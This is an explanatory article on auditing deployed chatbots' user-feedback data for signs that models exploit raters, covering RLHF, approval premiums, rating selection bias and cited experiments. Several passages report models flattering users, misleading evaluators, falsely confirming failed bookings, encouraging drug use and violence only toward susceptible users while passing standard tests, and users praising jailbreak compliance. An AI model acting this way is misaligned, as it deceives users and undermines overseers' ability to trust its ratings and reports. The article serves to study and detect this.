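# Auditing user feedback from deployed AI systems for signs that models exploit their raters

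## What user feedback is and how a model can exploit it

A feedback signal is any user reaction to an AI system that a company can count or train on. A chatbot user may click a thumbs-up, pick one of two answers shown side by side, or come back the next day. A programmer may accept or dismiss the code that an assistant suggests. Companies use these signals to judge their models, and some also train on them. An answer can please its reader without being right or useful, so a model whose training rewards pleasing answers may get better only at pleasing people. Auditing user feedback means searching the records of real use for signs that this has happened.

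### What happens to a thumbs-up

When a user of a chat app clicks the thumbs-up under an answer, the company gets a label for that answer and the conversation before it. The user may have liked the facts or hearing their own view repeated, and the company can't tell which from the click.

The simplest use of user feedback is monitoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes staff watching early usage and user feedback right after the release of a GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days for being too eager to please. The same account describes A/B tests before release, in which OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A good result counts in favour of launching.

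A thumbs-up can also become training data for a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Users leave it on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts measured in live tests. They therefore recommend using the classifier, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release. They also used it as a reward in training.

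User feedback can also influence a model less visibly, through the choice of training examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For a prompt from user traffic, a candidate model wrote several answers, a reward model scored them, and the best one entered the next training set if it cleared a threshold. The ranking was based partly on predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The team decided against rewarding a predicted thumbs-up directly. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the final concrete answer, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodnights are common.

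A company can truthfully say that it does not reward its models for thumbs-up clicks even when those clicks still shape the models. If it tries several candidates and ships the one with the most approval, this selection partly has the same effect as training on the clicks. The process also repeats across versions. Meta's character models went through 15 versions, and once they were public, conversations with one version supplied material for the next. An auditor reading the logs of a late version therefore sees reactions to a model that earlier reactions helped shape.

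### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to turn human judgments into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company starts with a model that can already continue text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. It then asks people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fits a reward model to their choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer gets a score r, and

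P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one, and a lead of two points means they should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β gives the score more influence. The procedure checks whether an answer is true only through the people whose choices the reward model imitates.

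Raters are traditionally paid annotators who follow written guidelines. User feedback, by contrast, is usually a single reaction to a single answer, with no second answer for comparison. The rater is also the person who asked the question. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, without testing it, that this makes the rewards favour agreement more, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it.

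### Approval, quality and exploitation

Approval is favourable feedback that a user gives at or near the time of the answer. Measured quality is how good the answer was by a standard independent of the user's reaction, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that is easier to measure: the probability that a model endorses a user's belief when the belief is false.

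A model exploits its raters when some feature of its answers other than their quality earns approval, and the model produces more of that feature because training or selection rewarded the approval. The model need not intend to do this.

Many bad answers that users like are simply mistakes. For example, a chatbot may give the wrong year for a treaty and get a thumbs-up from a user who doesn't know the right one. If the model would have given the same wrong year without feedback training, the training did not cause the error. Shapira and colleagues call such cases competency failures and exclude them. The usual test for sycophancy asks a question neutrally and then again with a hint such as "I think the answer is X". A model that is wrong both times probably lacks the knowledge, while one that is right at first and wrong after the hint has deferred to the user. Even deferring is not necessarily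 exploitation, because the model may have learned to do it from its initial training text, before anyone rated its answers.

Exploiting users also differs from satisfying their genuine preferences. Some users like a warm tone and would still like it if they knew everything relevant about the answer, so a company that trains its model to be warmer gives them what they want. But the same users might take back their thumbs-up for a reassuring answer about a lump if they learned that the reassurance was baseless. Auditors cannot distinguish these cases from the click alone, and where to draw the line is debatable.

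### Why anyone expects it

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train the model on a score that stands in for it. At first, answers improve as the score rises. Under harder training, the model moves towards kinds of answers that the score's makers rarely saw, where surface features such as length or deference can be enough to earn a high score.

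Shapira and colleagues make the argument exact for sycophancy. If a model agrees with a false belief with probability p before training, and agreeing answers score on average d points higher than correcting ones, then light training changes the rate of agreement by roughly

β · p(1 − p) · d.

With the invented values β = 0.5, p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. The sign of the change depends only on d, so the same training reduces sycophancy where raters reward correction. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the change is small if the model almost never agreed with the falsehood before training.

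They then checked how often d is positive. For each question containing a planted user mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they had a model write many answers and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30–40% comes from questions that researchers built to contain errors, so it is not a rate for ordinary traffic.

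Two experiments from 2024 had already tried to produce the effect from start to finish. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired people to judge each answer within 3 minutes and each program within 10. They ran the passage task with two different reward models, one built for the task and the other from general preferences on the public site Chatbot Arena. On the programming task, the model was rewarded automatically for passing the two easiest tests. Training raised the judges' approval in all three settings, with little or no gain in correctness.

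| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The figures in the table are weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They did not rerun the other settings, so their result does not rule out the effect there.

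In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from users rather than hired evaluators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a flight-booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the trained model confirmed bookings that did not exist. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when the simulated user would reward encouragement.

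Most importantly for auditors, the model still gave harmful answers to susceptible users when the researchers made them only 2% of the simulated therapy users. It picked them out by cues in their messages and behaved properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from those of the untrained model. Filtering the training data with a second model had mixed results. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began steering users away from booking at all.

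All the users in the experiment were simulated. The researchers chose how these users would react, and they concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They respond that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. That seems fair, but while the experiment shows what training does if such feedback exists, it doesn't measure how much of it real users give.

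The closest thing to a demonstration with real users is Meta's 2025 work on Love reactions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with no weight, a small weight and a larger weight on predicted Love reactions. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Users had approved of a feature, training rewarded it, and the model then produced more of it. The harm was mild, and extra goodbyes are much easier to notice than a well-argued wrong answer.

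### Experiments and observational audits

Experiments of this kind cannot establish what happens in a deployed product. Researchers pick prompts that can reveal the problem and usually train a small model against one or two rewards, while a company combines many. OpenAI describes a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy until other changes weakened its influence, so the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data might do harm in one combination of rewards and little in another. Only records of real use can show how often users reward bad answers and whether a particular model has changed in response.

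In an observational audit, the auditor analyses such records without assigning what users see. The people, questions and stakes are real, unlike in a simulation, but the auditor has to rule out other explanations that random assignment would have removed. Suppose that, in a month of logs, answers that agree with the user get more thumbs-up than answers that disagree. Users who are right tend to get answers that are both agreeable to them and correct, and people have good reason to like correct answers. Correctness is then a confounder because it affects both agreement and approval, so the two move together even if agreement itself has no effect on approval. Shapira and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on RLHF and sycophancy, describing most of it as observational and unable to separate a biased reward from the effects of the training method.

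In an A/B test, the company assigns users to models at random, so the test can show that the new model caused the difference between the groups. But companies usually measure approval or some other reaction. Nie and colleagues judged each new character model by how many users engaged with it over seven days and how much. In the test by Han and colleagues, with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily trained model received 28% more hearts than the baseline. That increase could have come from a better model or from one that had become good at collecting hearts. The researchers' own reading of conversations pointed to a downside, as did a helpfulness score that fell by 16%. That score came from another reward model, which Meta had trained on annotators' preferences.

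## Turning suspected exploitation into something measurable

To find out whether a new model's extra approval comes from better answers, an auditor needs to know whether the user approved of each rated answer, how good the answer was, and whether it had the feature under suspicion. The auditor also needs a record of the context, such as the topic and what the user had already said.

### The approval premium

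Let A be 1 if the user approved of an answer and 0 if not. Let Q be measured quality, which in the simplest case is either correct or wrong. F is 1 if the answer has the suspected feature, for instance agreement with a view the user has expressed, and X is the context. The approval premium for the feature is

P(A = 1 | F = 1, Q, X) − P(A = 1 | F = 0, Q, X).

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula compares approval rates with and without the feature, among answers of the same quality in the same context. If users approve of 80% of the wrong answers that agree with them and 30% of those that don't, the premium for agreement among wrong answers is 50 percentage points.

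The premium can also be negative. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decision tasks and let some of them consult a chatbot. People found the ordinary chatbot more useful and more enjoyable than a version instructed to be more sycophantic. An auditor therefore can't assume that users reward agreement, or that they keep rewarding it as it increases.

A feedback signal is exploitable if it rewards some feature of responses other than their quality. To show that a model has exploited the signal, the auditor must also show that this reward led the model to produce more of the feature. A signal can stay exploitable for years without being exploited, for example because the company never trains on it or because another reward signal penalises the feature.

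### An invented example

Suppose users rate 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and graders check each answer against a key. The company then releases a new version and repeats the exercise. The numbers below are invented, and users react to each type of answer the same way both times.

| Type of answer | Approval rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 90% | 400 | 380 |
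| Correct, disagrees | 70% | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong, agrees | 80% | 300 | 440 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 30% | 100 | 60 |
| **Approved answers** | | **770 (77.0%)** | **796 (79.6%)** |
| **Correct answers** | | **600 (60%)** | **500 (50%)** |

A thumbs-up for the old version is a fair guide to a good answer. About 65% of the approved answers are correct, against 43% of the rest. But a company that checked only this would miss that users also favor answers that agree with them. The approval rate for answers that agree with the user is 20 points higher among correct answers and 50 points higher among wrong ones.

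In the new version, approval rises by 2.6 points while accuracy falls by 10. If correct and wrong answers had each agreed with the user as often as before, the fall in accuracy would have lowered approval to 75.4%. The extra agreement added 4.2 points, which more than offset that drop, so a rising approval rate doesn't prove that a model has improved.

A premium alone does not mean that a chatbot gets more approval by being wrong. In this example, when a user is mistaken, agreeing gets approval 80% of the time and correcting the user gets it 70% of the time. If users had approved of wrong, agreeing answers only 60% of the time, the premium among wrong answers would still have been 30 points, but correcting the user would have gotten approval more often. The reward gap that Shapira and colleagues measured compares agreeing with a false belief to correcting it, so a positive gap is stronger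 evidence of a problem than a positive premium.

The example also shows why auditors should report the premium separately for correct and wrong answers. The average premium, weighted by the mix of answers, rises from 32 points for the old version to 35 for the new one, although the users have not changed.

With 1,000 ratings per version, chance would produce a difference in approval as large as 2.6 points about one time in six. The fall in accuracy is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation. A company with millions of ratings would see the rise in approval clearly, but it may not have graded enough answers to notice the fall in accuracy.

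### Holding quality and context fixed

When a question has one right answer and the user has stated a view, agreement and quality are hard to separate, because a correct answer agrees with the user only if the user is right. The 20-point premium among correct answers in the example therefore comes from comparing users who were right with users who were wrong. Users with mistaken views may be beginners, who may rate differently whatever the chatbot tells them. Adding "the user was right" to the context doesn't help, because the correct answers in each context would then either all agree with the user or all disagree.

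When a user is mistaken, a chatbot's wrong answer can repeat the user's error or make a different one, so the auditor can still make some comparison between wrong answers. The auditor can also compare feedback on answers that agree with mistaken users and answers that correct them. This comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, but it shows directly whether false agreement or correction gets better feedback. Praise is easier to study because a correct answer can come with or without a compliment.

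Context is easiest to hold fixed when one person rates several answers to the same prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 such ratings from 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset in which up to four models answered each opening prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points more on a 100-point scale, after they adjusted for the other features measured and for which model wrote it. If answers that agree with the user also tend to be longer, an audit that ignores length will attribute higher ratings to agreement when they are due to length.

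Users of a deployed chatbot usually see one answer per prompt, so an auditor has to match answers on whatever context the logs contain. That context should include only what came before the answer. Whether the user kept chatting, for example, may depend on whether the answer was agreeable, so adjusting for it can distort the premium.

Errors in grading quality can also distort the premium. Suppose the graders in the invented example mislabel one answer in five at random. The premium among answers they call wrong shrinks from 50 points to 39, because that group now includes some correct answers, while the premium among answers they call correct grows from 20 to 23. A rough quality measure can therefore understate the premium on wrong answers, where it does the most harm.

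### Showing that the reward caused the change

In the invented example, the share of answers that agree with the user rises from 70% to 82%. The table doesn't show the cause, and a model can become more agreeable without any training on user feedback.

One possible cause is personalisation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction or doubt, rose in all 14 models without any retraining, by an average of 7 percentage points. A company that launched a memory feature alongside a new model could see the same rise in its logs.

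Users may not be the only source of the reward for agreement. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge, whose instructions emphasised either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After training, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often.

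The best evidence that training on user feedback caused a suspected feature comes from comparing model versions that differ only in how much weight training gave that feedback, as in Meta's test with predicted hearts and goodbyes. If no such versions exist, an auditor with access to the reward model can use it to select the highest-scoring of many answers from an older model, then check whether the feature becomes more common. Outsiders usually have access to neither the versions nor the reward model. With a good sample of logs, they may be able to show that a feedback signal is exploitable, but they will struggle to show that a model has exploited it.

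### Choosing the feature and the quality measure

A useful feature is something that training could increase and that a grader can recognise without seeing the user's rating. Agreement in general is too broad, because it includes agreeing with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately graded whether the user's claim was valid. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

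On Chatbot Arena, this gap was 8.6 points overall. It was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, and 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was −2.3 points. These gaps are not quite approval premiums, because the researchers did not hold other aspects of answer quality fixed.

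A word count used to detect a feature may not match what readers notice. Chen and colleagues used numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for factual content, and cautionary phrases as a proxy for safety. Neither proxy was strongly related to how factual or safe participants found the answers, once the other features were controlled for. A script that counts phrases like "great question" may similarly miss most of the flattery that users respond to.

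A reward model trained on user feedback can't serve as the quality measure, because its scores predict users' reactions. The measure also needs to be separate from the feature, because an answer can be both sycophantic and useful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. On tasks with objectively correct answers, people who consulted it still did 0.12 standard deviations better than people with no chatbot. For tasks that depended on personal preference, the researchers had no direct measure of a good decision. They reported that participants felt more confident, but confidence is a user reaction and could not serve as Q in an audit. For such advice, an auditor might ask experts to grade answers without seeing the ratings, though the premium would then be only as credible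 as the experts' standard.

### Deciding before looking at the data

Auditors should settle on the feature, the quality measure and the context before they look at approval rates. Otherwise they can keep adjusting definitions, often without realising it, until a feature appears to raise approval. If an auditor tests 23 independent features, none of which affects approval, at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 69% chance that at least one will seem to matter.

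The first large study of this kind examined 23 features. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on qualities such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used the results to predict which answer people had preferred. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and being truthful each made an answer more likely to win. The 69% figure doesn't apply to their analysis because they used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero. When they varied the set-up, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. One weakness is that GPT-4 also judged which answer was more truthful, so its mistakes could have affected the apparent reward for agreement.

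Chen and colleagues show how to fix an analysis in advance and why it helps. They wrote a time-stamped plan before running their main models, though they did not register it publicly. They disclosed that they had already looked at the link between length and ratings, and they marked later additions as exploratory. One planned test asked whether people who said they valued helpfulness gave more weight to an answer's relevance. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.02), but not after the Holm correction, which accounted for the seven such tests and raised the p-value to 0.15. When the researchers used people's raw importance scores instead of scores relative to their other priorities, the corrected p-value was 0.025. Without a plan fixed in advance, an auditor could have seen both results and picked the type of score that supported the conclusion they wanted.

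An auditor who doesn't know which feature to suspect can search for candidates in one part of the data and test the most promising in another. A later month of logs is a good choice for the test because the auditor can also check whether the premium lasts.

### Whether people see what researchers call sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean quite different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in a personal conflict and supporting the user's political views. Two audits could both report that users rate sycophantic responses more highly, yet have measured different features.

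Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. Sycophancy ordinarily means behaviour meant to win someone's favour, but none of the studies they reviewed had measured whether people perceived the models' answers that way. The studies used methods such as giving the model a fictional user, asking it "Are you sure?" or having a second model grade its answers. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when no human has judged the behaviour.

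Later work partly meets this objection. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three studies read chatbot conversations and rate the chatbot's behaviour. In the second study, readers scored chatbots told to be agreeable and flattering at 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy, and chatbots told to challenge the user at 2.70. The ratings fell into three groups, which Rehani and colleagues call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious and more if they found it excited, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. An audit that combined all three in one score might find no premium because the effects of obsequiousness and excitement cancelled out.

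Those readers were judging other people's conversations, and the chatbots had been set up to differ sharply. People seem to notice less when they are the ones being flattered. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants could not tell a sycophantic chatbot's style from that of another chatbot, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports no significant difference in how often participants' written reflections described the AI as objective or unbiased (7% for a sycophantic AI, 8% for a non-sycophantic one). But some users do notice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained that its constant validation made its feedback meaningless, while others valued the validation.

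Batzner and colleagues are right about the word "sycophancy", but their objection matters less for the approval premium, because a feature can earn approval without the user noticing it. Asking raters whether an answer flattered them would also mean that the feature and the approval were no longer measured separately, since someone who liked the answer may be less willing to call it flattery. It is better to have other people label the feature without seeing the rating, and to call it agreement or praise unless they judge it sycophantic.

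Even careful labellers disagree. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labelled 48 conversations, and pairs of them agreed on the final label 86.1% of the time on average. Language models can label far more answers, and the grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. But a model's errors may run mostly in one direction. In a study of AI tutors, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), researchers reviewed 530 cases in which two model judges disagreed and decided that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 100 cases in which the judges agreed and found 10 sycophantic answers that both had passed. A judge that misses many sycophantic answers puts them in the comparison group, which will usually make the premium look smaller than it is. If the judge is more likely to miss sycophancy in polished answers,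 which users also tend to like, the error can be harder to predict. Auditors should therefore have people check a sample of the labels, separately for approved and unapproved answers.

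## Checking who gives feedback and what a rating records

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, and the few who do may differ from the rest. This selection into rating can distort both the overall approval rate and the approval premium, so an auditor should look for it before estimating either.

### How silent users affect the figures

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the chatbot gets 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Its positivity rate, the share of all thumbs ratings that are thumbs-up, is then only 57%.

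More generally, let s be the share of users who are satisfied, p the positivity rate, and k how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate. Then

p / (1 − p) = (1/k) · s / (1 − s).

The formula doesn't include the share of users who rate, so collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't bring p closer to s.

To estimate the share of users who were satisfied (s) from the share of ratings that were positive (p), an auditor needs to know how likely satisfied users are to rate compared with dissatisfied ones (k), which can't be calculated from the ratings alone. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of the ratings in a sample of roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers were thumbs-up. That would mean about 95% of users were satisfied if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate, but only 67% if satisfied users were three times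 as likely to.

An auditor can learn very little about the overall approval rate without making an assumption about the users who don't leave ratings. Suppose users rate 2% of conversations and 80% of those ratings are positive. The auditor then knows that users approved of 1.6% of all conversations and disapproved of 0.4%, but doesn't know what they thought of the other 98%. The approval rate over all conversations could therefore be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the users who didn't rate, and the auditor should state it.

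Selection changes the approval premium too. In the previous section's invented example, users approved of 80% of the wrong answers that agreed with them and 30% of the other wrong answers, a premium of 50 percentage points. If dissatisfied users had been three times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, the approval rates among ratings would have been 57% and 12.5%, a premium of 45 points. Among correct answers, the same selection would have raised the premium from 20 points to 31. An auditor can avoid this distortion by using the ratio of the odds of approval instead of the difference in percentages, because selection of this kind divides the odds in both groups by the same k.

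Comparing odds doesn't help if the feature itself affects who rates. Suppose users like agreement and correction equally, with 80% satisfied in each case, but people who resent a correction are three times as likely to rate as anyone else. The ratings would then show 80% approval for agreement and 57% for correction, a 23-point gap even though users don't prefer agreement.

### How many conversations get a rating

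Published feedback rates are low. Users of the Meta AI chatbot left a Love reaction on about 0.1% of messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. The sample left out anyone with ten or fewer requests, so these rates describe fairly regular users. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a rate of 2.5% for a public web app that writes review comments, probably for researchers. Of 27,587 comments, 407 got a like and 283 got a dislike.

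People rate far more often when asked. In a trial of an AI agent for analysing genomes, the researchers asked participants for feedback on each completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) does not treat this 86.5% as a response rate, because one analysis could take several conversations. Trial participants are also probably more diligent than ordinary users, and perhaps more polite.

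Auditors may still have to use thumbs data because little other data is kept. Anthropic keeps rated conversations with its chatbot Claude for longer than ordinary ones, so *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used them to study changes over time. The paper warns in its appendix that people may be more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations, and advises against comparing rates in this data with rates in general traffic. It treats trends within the thumbs data as informative. That is reasonable as long as the mix of raters stays about the same, which an auditor needs to check.

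### What a click refers to

Even if every user rated every answer, a rating might be a reaction to something other than the answer. Nie and colleagues at Meta ran into this problem when they trained models to predict five signals from users of the company's AI characters: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a Love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They found four biases that a chatbot could exploit if they rewarded it for high predictions.

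Timing explains both the missing thumbs-up on clarifying questions and the ratings users click while saying goodbye. A clarifying question may get no thumbs-up even if it made the final answer possible. An auditor who compares ratings of questions and answers without accounting for their place in the conversation could conclude that users dislike being asked questions.

The third bias is that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the task, without judging the answer. The fourth is that the predictions relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Someone who is already cheerful may react well to almost anything. Nie and colleagues don't report how large any of the four biases are, so their report is better evidence that the biases occur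 than that they are large.

Apparent user satisfaction also differs between tasks in OpenAI's data. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge from each user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. They found more than seven good reactions for each bad one in self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, but 1.7 for images and other media. If a chatbot's users shift from making pictures to making small talk, its overall ratio will improve even if no answer gets better.

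Because of these biases, and because one version failed in live testing, Meta's team used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct reward. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues say this kept the new model's win rate, as judged by their reward models, below 70%, a level they associate with over-optimisation. This limit reduces the pressure on the chatbot, but the ranking can still favour a friendly goodbye.

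The same team found that a chatbot's habit can grow without being rewarded. They removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An auditor who saw that rise in the logs might wrongly blame user feedback.

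Other buttons can be as ambiguous as a thumbs-up. The web app for review comments had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users clicked it on 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked, apparently because some used it to dismiss comments they disagreed with. A company that counted those clicks as successes would reward some comments its users had rejected.

A quick score may also differ from what the same person says when asked to explain. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated interviewer questioned people about a chatbot they had used. The scores people gave directly were much more lenient than the scores software assigned to their interview answers, and the two were only weakly correlated. A harsh scoring system could explain some of the difference in leniency, but it would less easily explain the weak correlation.

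### Feedback written in the conversation

Users also react in words, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or asking the same thing again, and they do this for many more answers than they rate with the buttons. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of each message a developer sent after an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, together about 13 times as many turns as received a thumbs rating. When two of the researchers labelled 150 turns by hand, their final labels matched the model's 75% of the time.

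Written reactions have their own selection problem. A third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so the count misses developers who got the right answer at once and left. Developers also have more reason to complain, which may get them a better answer, than to say thanks. That may be why written reactions at Google were mostly negative while thumbs on ChatGPT were mostly positive, though the products and users differ too.

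Feedback is much more common under a broader definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, later dropping one. Some of the conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. The rest came from LMSYS, whose users were mostly testing models on Chatbot Arena. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. Most of the feedback was labelled negative, but that category included rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail. A user who asked for labels on a chart could therefore be counted as giving negative feedback while being happy with the chart so far.

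The praise is more worrying because, in both LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Many of the LMSYS prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average. Praise can therefore mean different things depending on who uses the product and why.

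These comparisons relied on software to find the feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, the software found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. OpenAI's classifier of users' next messages agreed with human labels only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement among the human labellers was also low, at 0.20, whereas two of the researchers in the WildChat and LMSYS study reached 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's labellers could not see the chatbot's answer.

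Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Their simplest method rewarded answers that had drawn praise and penalised those that had drawn complaints. On WildBench, a set of hard questions from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral's score rose with both, though only barely with one of them.

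They also tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote new answers to prompts that had led to complaints, given either the original request and the complaint or the request alone. They then trained the small models on these answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions, including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered scores in all four. With WildChat data, for example, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the complaint included and 28.0 without it.

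GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and a later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), argues that such judges are the problem. Its experiment used four faulty copies of each of 500 good answers, each copy with a different kind of error, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing crucial detail. Two models revised the 2,000 copies with and without simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error. The feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's by 32 or 35 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

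On 1,000 real complaints from public conversation logs, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that changes in style swayed the judge and that it missed errors the revising model had also missed.

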